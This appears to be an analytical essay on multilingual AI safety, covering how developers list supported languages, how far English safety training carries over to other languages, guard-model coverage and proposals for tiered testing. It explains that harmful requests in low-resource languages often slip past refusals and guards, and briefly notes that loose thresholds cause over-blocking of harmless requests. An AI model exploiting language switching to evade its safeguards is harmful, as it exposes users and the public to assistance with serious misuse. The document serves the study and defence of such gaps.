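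There is some evidence that careful wording gets lost before it reaches customers. Meta wrote that it trained Muse Glimmer on data from more than 100 languages. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, changed this to "multilingual support across more than 100 languages" on its product page, *Muse Glimmer 30B*. If a specialist company reads a statement about training data as a claim of support, ordinary users can hardly be expected to distinguish the two. The example concerns ability, though, and doesn't show that anyone assumed the model was safe in all those languages.

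No regulator appears to have applied the deception test to a claim about which languages an AI model supports. The nearest case may be the FTC's 2025 action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate and said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. A developer that claims support for 140 languages based on English safety tests is also asking people to rely on evidence narrower than its claim. But Workado had claimed a specific accuracy, and the FTC had a test result that contradicted it. A regulator examining Gemma would have no stated safety level to check and perhaps no test results in Hindi.

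### Three strengths of the demand

People who want to tie language lists to safety testing may be asking for different things. The mildest demand would let a developer list any language as long as it says which ones it tested. A stricter demand would require equivalent tests in every listed language, with similar numbers of harmful and acceptable requests, the same subjects and the same grading standard. The strictest would allow a language on the list only if the model reaches a minimum score on safety tests in that language.

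The number of languages a developer lists, the number it tests for safety and the number that meet a safety threshold can differ widely, as an invented model called Heron shows. Its developer lists 40 languages and has tested safety in six, including French, where the harmless response rate was 97%, and Swahili, where it was 88%. The company can afford to test 14 more, but Nepali is in neither group. After those tests, 13 of the 20 tested languages reach a harmless response rate of 95%.

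| What the developer must do | Languages on the list | French | Swahili | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Say what it tested | 40 | Listed as tested | Listed as tested | Listed as untested |
| Run equivalent tests in every listed language | 20 | Listed | Listed | Dropped |
| Reach 95% in every listed language | 13 | Listed | Dropped | Dropped |

Disclosure takes almost no effort, but developers and researchers often neglect it. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that studies of English were poor at documenting which language they covered. Disclosure also doesn't change how Heron behaves in Nepali, though it gives a Nepali speaker a warning if it reaches her.

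Equivalent testing is far more expensive. At the scale Meta used for Llama 3.1, testing Heron's other 34 languages would take about 136,000 prompts, and somebody would have to write or translate them and check the grading. Heron's developer could not take most of them from existing benchmarks, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. Swahili would also stay on the list under this requirement, although Heron helps with about one in eight harmful requests in that language. Unless the developer also publishes the scores, a buyer will see no difference between Swahili and French.

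Requiring a minimum result removes Swahili from the list, but deciding where to set the minimum is hard. The requirement also has to cover over-refusal and include a rule for close results. If Heron scores 95.5% on 1,000 harmful requests in Thai, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so its true rate could be above or below 95%. A developer that sets its own minimum can choose a low one, and if it keeps the minimum secret, as Meta did, outsiders have no way to object.

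For that reason, disclosure matters even to someone who wants a minimum standard. Meta's 2024 card contains the strictest of the three demands, but a buyer could check less with it than with a table of results by language that had no pass mark.

### Shorter lists, same models

The main objection to the two stricter demands comes from defenders of the ability view. They argue that developers would delete languages from their lists and people would keep using the models in those languages.

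Meta suggests a system prompt for Llama 4 that names the twelve languages the model speaks and then instructs it to reply in the language the user writes in. Someone who writes in Swahili, which is not one of the twelve, will presumably get an answer in Swahili. Meta can't easily find out how often that happens. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, once people have downloaded a Llama model, Meta cannot see what they type or what the model answers unless they send it to Meta or publish it. The out-of-scope clause is therefore mostly a warning to conscientious developers.

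Such a warning still has some value, and the company behind Heron could add to it by publishing a second list, of languages in which the model works but has not been tested for safety. Meta's 2024 card made a start on this, but it referred only to "other languages" without naming them. A company that runs its own chatbot can do more than the developer of a downloadable model. It could detect when a user is writing in an untested language and show a notice or apply stricter filters.

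A strict list can also grow. Meta's list went from eight languages to twelve in about nine months, and a company that wants customers in Indonesia has a commercial reason to add Indonesian. The expansion would be better evidence if Meta had confirmed that the four new languages passed the same thresholds as the first eight.

The objection has most force against a minimum result, which would cut Heron's list by two thirds, and none against disclosure, which removes nothing.

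However, developers could stop publishing their lists more easily than they could shorten them. A rule about "supported languages" would not cover the Muse Glimmer card, because Meta claims only to have trained the model on more than 100 languages. The rule would have to apply to any statement that invites people to use a model in a language, whatever verb the developer uses. The FTC already judges advertisements this way, by the overall impression they create. Meta could comply fairly easily in Glimmer's case by naming the languages in the "strongly supported set" it evidently has in mind and saying which of them it had tested for safety.

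## The view that testing should follow risk, whatever languages are listed

On this view, developers should decide what to test by working out where harm could come from, and a list of supported languages is a poor guide to that. A person who wants a model's help with a serious crime has no reason to keep to the listed languages. If the model refuses in French but helps in a language its developer never mentioned, that person can get around the refusal by switching languages.

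For severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, every language the model can handle matters. Suppose a model refuses 99% of such requests in each of 12 listed languages and 80% in one unlisted language. Its average refusal rate over the 13 languages is about 97.5%, but someone who tries them all will find the one where it refuses only 80%.

Ordinary users mostly write in their own language, so the risk to them depends on how many people use each language and what they ask about. Suppose people have 10 million conversations a month with a model in Polish. One in 1,000 concerns something sensitive, such as self-harm, and the model handles 2% of those badly, giving 200 bad answers. Maithili has only 200,000 conversations a month, but the model handles 20% of the sensitive ones badly. If sensitive subjects are as rare as in Polish, that makes 40 bad answers, and the developer would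 prevent more harm by working on Polish. If most of the Maithili conversations come through a health service and one in 20 is sensitive, the number of bad Maithili answers rises to 2,000.

Bhatia and colleagues similarly argue that testing should depend on how a model is used. For a service that gives out reproductive health information in Tagalog, they would test the model on that subject, with prompts that reflect social and cultural barriers in the Philippines, because a general Tagalog test would reveal less. Meta already chose the languages for its Muse Spark safety tests based on use.

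### Languages a model can handle

Testing every language a model can handle requires knowing which ones those are. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, argue that most models have "incidental multilingualism", meaning their ability in many languages is a side effect of training on huge collections of web text. Because this ability wasn't designed, nobody has a reliable record of how far it extends.

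The researchers asked five models which languages they supported, using 20 differently worded prompts in English. They then asked each model to write a sentence in every language it had named, and used a program called GlotLID to check whether each sentence was in the intended language.

| Model | Languages named at least once | Languages confirmed at least once | Languages confirmed for all 20 prompts |
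|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |

A deployer evidently can't find out which languages a model supports by asking it. Llama 4 Maverick generated lists of between one and 183 languages, depending on the wording of the prompt. These lists also aren't evidence of what developers claim. Meta lists twelve languages for Llama 4, about a tenth of the number in which the model produced a confirmed sentence.

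The models could also handle languages missing from their own lists. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, a language of northern Sumatra, and then translated an Acehnese sentence into English. Llama 4 Maverick did the same with Welsh. Mukherjee and colleagues call these contradictions, but a model might be able to read a language well enough to translate from it without being able to write it. Reading may be enough for misuse, because the model can answer in English or computer code.

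The team's programming tests suggest how far this could extend. Five models were given tasks in about 200 languages, and code from the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, worked about 85% of the time. The models were allowed to decline these tasks and three other kinds, but they typically attempted more than 94% of requests, even though many of the results were wrong.

The team did not send harmful requests, so the study shows how many languages the models can work in but not how safe they are in each. The counts are also rough. On sample texts whose language was known, GlotLID gave exactly the right code only 81% of the time, partly because it sometimes separates dialects differently.

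Mukherjee and colleagues want models to decline when they can't reliably support a language. A list of supported languages would then be a much better guide to risk, because the model would decline requests in languages that weren't on it. But this would also cut off people who get some use out of a mediocre answer. It is also hard to decide which languages belong on the list. The researchers give the example of Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, which a model that is good at Spanish and Portuguese may understand without being able to write it.

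### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most detailed plan for testing by risk comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers. Its brief of July 2026 covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Since no developer can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests sorting them into three tiers:

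- full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages
- basic evaluation for a further set
- a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted spending on research

A developer would choose languages for full evaluation based on the number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the available resources, and the variety of language families and scripts. The choice would not depend on whether the developer lists a language as supported.

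The criteria can conflict. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum counts low-resource status as a reason to cover a language, because safety training tends to be weaker in such languages, but it also makes full evaluation depend on available resources. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers and a script that few other languages use, which are reasons for full evaluation, but it has little test data and few experts who could write more. The Forum doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria against each other, and it doesn't place any language in a tier.

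For jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, the Forum recommends a broader threshold, because attackers can use any language, including one with few ordinary users. A developer might give a small language only basic tests of what the model knows about dangerous biology, but still have native speakers try to get around the model's safety training. The Forum lets developers decide how much broader the threshold should be.

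The Forum also wants these tests to measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could have done without it. A refusal rate doesn't measure that. Testers need a baseline for each language, such as what someone could find by searching the web in that language. If there is little technical material online in Amharic, a model's explanation in Amharic could add more for someone who reads only Amharic than the same explanation in English would for an English reader. Uplift also depends on local conditions, so an answer that carries little risk in one country may be real help to an attacker in another where controls on biological materials are weak.

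The Forum's advice to test the model and the deployed product separately also helps a developer choose a remedy. The developer can retrain the model if the problem is there, or extend the filter to the language if the filter is failing.

### Guard models have their own languages

The filter is often a guard model, which may cover different languages from the model it protects. For Llama Guard 4, released with Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta reported results in English and an average over seven other languages. The seven exclude Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese, which Meta had just added to the main model's list. Google's 2024 text guard model, ShieldGemma, is for English, while Google claims that Gemma 3 supports over 140 languages. Alibaba, by contrast, claims 119 languages and dialects for its 2025 guard model, Qwen3Guard, the same number as for the Qwen3 models.

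A product can be much less safe if its guard doesn't work in a language the model supports. Suppose a model lists Tagalog as supported and gives a harmful answer to 10% of dangerous requests in it. A guard that works in Tagalog and blocks 80% of those answers would reduce the figure to 2%. With a guard that can't recognise harm in Tagalog, it would stay at 10%.

A guard that covers many languages could make up for a model whose safety training was mostly in English. But a language with little text is likely to be difficult for both the guard and the model, so a developer can't assume that the guard will catch what the model misses. People can also run open-weight models without a guard, so only tests of the model itself are relevant to the risk of severe misuse of these models.

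### The New Delhi commitments

Developers have already promised some testing that doesn't depend on which languages they list. The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. One of the two commitments is about publishing data on how people use AI. Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi* quotes India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describing the other as "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations of AI systems" so that AI works across languages, cultures and real uses, "especially in the Global South".

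The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India’s AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026) names eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, plus the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count thirteen signatories in *For People, Planet, and Progress*.

None of it is binding. The Asia Group's summary says companies are to publish the usage data by the next summit, but it gives no deadline for the multilingual tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework. That framework is also voluntary, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), and was under revision in March.

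The commitment also seems to be mainly about whether AI works well. Vaishnaw's summary does not mention safety, and Singh and colleagues note that the word does not appear in the declaration that governments endorsed at the same summit. A company could probably keep its promise by testing how well its model answers farming questions in Telugu, without sending it any harmful requests. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that many risks discussed in the corridors were left out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped binding international agreements would follow.

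Anthropic's work in India fits that reading. Shortly before the signing, Anthropic's *Bengaluru office partnerships across India* described efforts to improve Claude in ten Indian languages. It also announced plans to build tests on subjects such as agriculture and law with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and release them publicly. Six months after the signing, NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* reported on a pilot in which Karya had native speakers and farming experts evaluate Claude in Indian languages. These evaluators caught problems that automated tests had missed. This testing follows how people use the model, much as the risk view recommends, but it measures usefulness rather than safety. Hindi was the only one of the ten languages in the main safety test for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September.

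Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the commitment but worry that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want evaluators whom the companies did not pick, and they want companies to publish detailed results periodically, even for tests run in-house.

### What happens to languages at the bottom

Sorting languages by risk could make weak protection permanent. If a model works poorly in Maithili, few people use it in Maithili, so the developer sees little reason to test it there. Without tests, nobody collects the data needed to improve the model, and that shortage of data counts against Maithili when the developer next assigns tiers. In the first Maithili example above, working on Polish would prevent more bad answers, but a Maithili speaker with a sensitive question would still be ten times as likely as a Polish speaker to get a bad answer.

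Defenders of tiers can reply that developers already neglect these languages, and that a floor with a research budget would be an improvement. That is true, but the Forum sets no date for reviewing which tier a language belongs in. It calls for regular updates to the tests, mainly because test questions leak into training data, and developers could review the tiers on the same schedule. They could also commit in advance to moving a language up once its use passes a stated level.

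A "minimum safety floor" means little without a number, and the Forum gives none, so very different standards could fit the term. Suppose a model's harmless response rate in English is 99%. A floor of 90% would allow ten times as many failures in Maithili as in English, while a rule that failures may be at most twice as common would require 98%.

Setting the floor as a number would at least show how much testing it requires. If a model handles 150 harmful requests in a language without failing, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in that language is below 2%. Testing 140 languages this way would take 21,000 requests, compared with 560,000 if each language were tested at the scale Meta used for Llama 3.1. A large developer could manage the smaller test. But a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail it more often than not, so the developer would need more requests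 to avoid rejecting models that meet the floor. For weapons and cyberattacks, where one success could be catastrophic, a 2% failure rate may be far too high, and the floor would have to limit uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

Outsiders would also find a ranking by risk harder to check than a list of supported languages. Anyone can see that Indonesian is on Meta's list for Llama 4, but a developer may not want to share the information it uses to judge where attackers are active. Publishing the whole ranking could show attackers which languages are tested least. The developer could still publish the minimum level of testing, the ranking criteria and its results on everyday harms such as self-harm, and share the rest with a government safety institute.

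## Does safety training carry over from one language to another?

Suppose a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests using only English examples. Its failure rate on such requests falls from 80% to 10% in English, to 17% in Thai, and to 66% in Zulu. Nine-tenths of the English improvement has carried over to Thai, but only a fifth to Zulu.

A developer that claims support for 140 languages but does its safety training in only a handful is relying on much of that training to carry over to the rest. Tests in a few languages can give some indication of how safe the model is in the others if the amount of carry-over is predictable; otherwise, each language needs its own test.

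### How preference training works

Developers often teach refusals with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request. Typically, one answer is a refusal and the other gives the harmful help. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method.

A model assigns a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities are tiny, so the software works with their logarithms, which are negative numbers that get closer to zero as an answer becomes likelier. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. For each pair, it measures how much likelier the safe answer has become since then, and subtracts the same measure for the unsafe answer:

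gap = β × [(log p(safe) − log p₀(safe)) − (log p(unsafe) − log p₀(unsafe))]

loss = −log σ(gap)

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and β is a setting that controls how strongly changes count. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which widens the gap.

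Suppose the frozen copy gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −15, so the harmful answer is more likely. When training starts, the model and the copy are identical, so the gap is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the model gives the refusal −12 and the harmful answer −27. The refusal has gained 8 and the harmful answer has lost 12, so with β at 0.1 the gap is 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2. The loss is now 0.13, and the refusal is more likely than the harmful answer.

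The formula has no term for language. If all the pairs are in English, the software never processes a Zulu answer, and the model's behaviour in Zulu changes only because Zulu and English share parameters.

### English training that worked in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested how far this sharing goes. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models openings that tend to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages, and collected 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

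| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters to save computing power. The training also made the text from all six models somewhat less fluent.

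To find out why English examples had worked in Korean or Russian, the researchers examined mGPT's neurons, small units that respond to patterns in a text and make certain next words likelier. Out of 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that were active on toxic openings and promoted toxic words. Some of these promoted words with the same meaning in several languages. The English training had made the 36 less active across the languages. When the researchers reduced their activity directly in the model without that training, average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good evidence that the shared neurons cause much of the toxicity.

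In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues explain this difference by how similarly the model represents each language and English. They measured similarity by how often a sentence's internal representation could be used to pick out its English translation from a set. The correlation between this score and the fall in toxicity was 0.73, so the score accounts for about half of the variation between languages.

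The seven languages that gained most are related to English and use the Latin alphabet. Czech gained less, though it also uses the Latin alphabet and is a more distant relative of English. It was among the four languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining, so the amount of text seems to matter as well as the resemblance to English.

The study has two limitations that matter for claims that a model supports a language. It covers only high- and mid-resource languages, because the tool that scored toxicity didn't handle others. It also measured abusive language rather than refusals. A model can become less abusive by avoiding certain words, but refusing to help with a crime requires it to recognize what the request is for.

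### Weaker results for refusals

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result for harmful requests. The team machine-translated English safety data into nine other languages, which gave them five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They started from the pretrained version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained it on all ten languages together, first by having it imitate good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores its answers. They also tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

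| Version of Llama 2 | Failure rate, high-resource | Failure rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained to imitate good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Then trained with reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the failure rates for high-resource and low-resource languages were only 3 points apart. In Meta's chat version they were 21 points apart, because the training had reduced failures much more in the high-resource languages. These rates exclude answers unrelated to the request.

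This is more worrying than a failure of English training to carry over to Hausa, because the team's training data included Hausa. Part of the problem was the second model, called a reward model. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. The reinforcement learning was therefore rewarding answers in languages such as Igbo more or less at random.

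Shen and colleagues blame pretraining, arguing that safety training has little to build on in a model pretrained on very little Hausa. To check this, they repeated the imitation training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that had received extra pretraining on multilingual text. The failure rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages, but it fell by the same 2.4 points in the high-resource ones, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Their explanation is plausible, but this test gives it little support. Bad translation could also be responsible, because training on garbled Hausa might fail even in a model that handled Hausa well.

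A newer experiment, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), separates English training from multilingual training more cleanly. It used two sizes of Llama 3.1 that others had stripped of most of their safety training. The researchers retrained both models with DPO on refusals in all or some of 12 European languages, then tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each language. They classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, though Polish has far more text online than Hausa.

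| Languages in the training | 8 billion parameters, high-resource | 8 billion, low-resource | 70 billion, high-resource | 70 billion, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English examples alone removed most failures in every language group. Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that training in English is not enough, and they are right about the larger model. After English-only training, it failed on 9.1% of requests in the low-resource group, compared with 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. With the smaller model, English alone worked better for that group than all 12 languages together, so safety training evidently doesn't always carry over better in a bigger model.

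The experiment probably makes carry-over look easier than it is. Meta had once trained these models for safety, and the English examples may have revived what remained of that training after it was stripped out. The test requests came from the same automated process as the training requests and covered the same crimes. All 12 languages also use the Latin alphabet. The 12-language training set had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage over the English set could come from size.

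### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked for the cause of these differences inside models. As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can subtract the average activations for many harmless requests from the average for many harmful ones. They call the result the refusal direction because it tracks the model's tendency to refuse.

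Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation in English is (6, 3) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, (4, 2). If the averages in Thai are (5, 4) and (3, 3), the direction is (2, 1). The two directions are parallel, since both go two steps across for each step up. But the Thai averages are only half as far apart, so the model can more easily mistake a harmful request for a harmless one.

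Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found roughly this pattern in three open-weight models. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions for the different languages were approximately parallel. The models seem to represent "refuse this" in one way rather than separately for each language, which would explain how English training can work in German at all.

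Wang and colleagues also measured how cleanly the harmful and harmless requests separated, using a score that is 1 for two distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. Harmful requests that the model complied with lay between the two groups. They conclude that poor separation is a key reason why translating a harmful request can keep a model from refusing it.

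Yoruba doesn't fit that explanation well. Its separation score in the same model was 0.32, higher than German's, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The researchers' explanation is that the Yoruba requests form compact groups that are still close together. A developer therefore couldn't use the score to decide which languages are safe. The directions may also look more alike than they should, because the team computed them from harmful requests that the model was already inclined to refuse. In Yoruba, that leaves out many of the harmful requests that the model complies with.

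Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the set, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The refusal direction in Belarusian was close to the English one. At the layer where English refusals are clearest, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one, so the two were nearly unrelated. A closer match appeared in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier ones for Tajik. The model may therefore represent harmful requests in these languages, but at a different stage of processing.

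The model complied with about 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ivanova tested only one model and, not being a native speaker, checked the machine translations through related languages, with the least confidence in Bashkir. Even so, "universal" now looks too strong a word for the refusal direction. It is shared among languages the model already handles fairly safely, and a developer can't assume that a given low-resource language is one of them.

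### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that helps with a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In the first case, the model probably needs training on much more Amharic text, while in the second it may need only a small adjustment.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that the second explanation covers many cases. They took a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in 13 others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Sinhala, harmful requests tended to score lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the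 level at which the model refuses.

Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, which made the models refuse more selectively without retraining. Any large developer could afford to collect that many examples in each of 140 languages.

A serious objection to their test is that the harmless requests were on unrelated subjects, so a model could have told the two groups apart by words such as "bomb" without understanding the requests. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeats the test with harmless requests worded like harmful ones, in the way that asking how to kill a computer process resembles asking how to kill a person. In a Qwen2.5 model, this lowered the accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones.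 A good part of the model's apparent understanding in low-resource languages was probably a reaction to alarming words. If the threshold for blocking requests is set using easy examples, a farmer who asks how to kill weevils might be blocked.

Other studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that both explanations are partly right, depending on the language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a model that detected harm in much the same way in English and several Indian languages, with a similarity of 0.90 out of 1. Refusal formed in later layers, along a direction nearly unrelated to the one for harm, so the model could refuse more reliably in some languages than in others even when it detected harm equally well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of three models, likewise found that a usable signal of harm was often present but too weakly connected to refusal. In the lowest-resource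 languages, though, the signal's accuracy fell towards chance.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the model's English safety representations, whether they were literal translations or adapted to local culture. A developer may therefore be able to fix much of the problem in Hindi with little effort, but for the languages with the least text, it would probably have to improve the model's grasp of the language first.

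### Using English as the target

If a model is safe in English, its behaviour there could serve as a standard for other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, built a training method on this idea, called multilingual reward-gap optimisation. It uses a simpler gap than DPO's, with no frozen copy in the formula:

reward gap = log p(safe) ÷ length of safe answer − log p(unsafe) ÷ length of unsafe answer

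If a 10-token refusal has a log-probability of −8 (−0.8 per token) and a 40-token harmful answer has one of −96 (−2.4 per token), the reward gap is the difference between the per-token values, 1.6. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be short, and a long answer has a low total probability even if each token in it is likely.

The researchers measured the gap on 100 translated examples per language and compared it with how often the model gave unsafe answers.

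| Language | Llama 3.1: reward gap | Llama 3.1: unsafe answers | Gemma 2: reward gap | Gemma 2: unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% |

A wider gap goes with safer answers because a model uses these same probabilities to write them. When the gap is wide, each step of a refusal is much more likely than each step of a harmful answer. In Swahili, Llama 3.1 gives the two almost equal probabilities. But gaps aren't comparable between models. Gemma 2 has a gap of 0.41 in Swahili and gives unsafe answers 26% of the time, while Llama 3.1 has a slightly smaller gap in Chinese and gives unsafe answers slightly less often.

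DPO keeps pushing the safe and unsafe answers apart without a fixed target. MPO gives each example a target, the original model's reward gap on the English version of the same pair. The training penalises the squared difference between this target and the gap in the other language. A second penalty keeps the model's internal representations of English close to what they were, so that its English doesn't get worse.

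With only 100 examples translated into six languages, MPO cut Llama 3.1's average failure rate on a multilingual test from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same data cut it to 14.7%. The difference was much larger in Swahili, where MPO cut the rate from 37.8% to 10.8% and DPO only to 37.1%. The team counted only meaningful refusals as safe, so some of the Swahili failures may have been nonsense. Using English as the target was important to MPO's success. When the researchers used the Swahili gap instead of the English one as the target for the other languages, the average failure rate rose to 44.5%.

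MPO reduced failures less in Gemma 2, which was safer to begin with. Gemma 2's failure rate in Bengali fell from 20.3% to 16.5%. Zhao and colleagues didn't test MPO on models larger than about 9 billion parameters. MPO still needs examples in every language it is meant to improve, so the results don't show that a developer can make a model safe in Maithili without any Maithili data.

Several newer methods need less data of this kind. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses translated requests but no ready-made answers to them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a method by Bu and colleagues that trains a model to represent a request consistently across languages, also without answers in the target languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and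 Hwang, 2026) takes layers from a model trained for safety in English and inserts them into models adapted to low-resource languages. This made the adapted models less harmful and left their general ability about the same.

Developers who use such methods need to check usefulness as well as safety. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) finds that safety training can make answers worse in some languages without affecting those in English, and attributes much of the decline to training methods designed around English.

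### What carry-over depends on

The best-supported explanation is the language's share of the pretraining text. Lemofouet and colleagues report that several studies they reviewed identify it as the main bottleneck, and it fits both the small gains in Hindi and Czech and the large ones in Spanish. This explanation is hard to test directly because most developers don't publish their language mix and few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model twice with different amounts of Hausa.

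Script also matters, partly because of how models split text into tokens. A common English word may be a single token, while a word in a script with little training text can break into many fragments that mean little by themselves. The review links this to less reliable refusals. Tajik may show a related problem. Tajik and Persian speakers can understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic, so a model may not be able to apply what it learned from Persian text. Ivanova didn't test Persian, so this is a guess.

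The model also has to understand the request. A language's share of the pretraining data and its script probably affect safety mainly by changing how well the model understands requests, as the tests with look-alike requests suggest. But a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it.

Later changes to a model can undo safety training that carried over from one language to another. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that training a safe model on a new language can weaken its safety even if all the new data is harmless. A company that adapts Llama to Indonesian therefore can't rely on Meta's safety results for the original model, even in English.

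### Could a developer test a sample and infer the rest?

A developer that knew what determines whether safety training carries over between languages could test 20 well-chosen languages, work out how safety varies with script, language family and share of the pretraining data, and predict the results for the other 120. This would take far less work than testing all 140.

Something similar works for mathematics. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicts how well models would solve school mathematics problems in a language left out of the calculation. The predictions for a particular model were off by about 6 percentage points on average, or about 4 if the researchers had results from ten problem templates in that language. Work on guard models is also somewhat encouraging. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained on representative languages from eight clusters and tested on others, including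 low-resource ones.

A prediction error of 6 percentage points is much more serious for safety than for mathematics. Users get a slightly worse tutor if a developer predicts a math score of 80% and the actual score is 74%. But if the developer predicts a failure rate of 2% and the actual rate is 8%, the model gives four times as many harmful answers as expected. Testing ten harmful requests in each language would be too few to tell those two rates apart.

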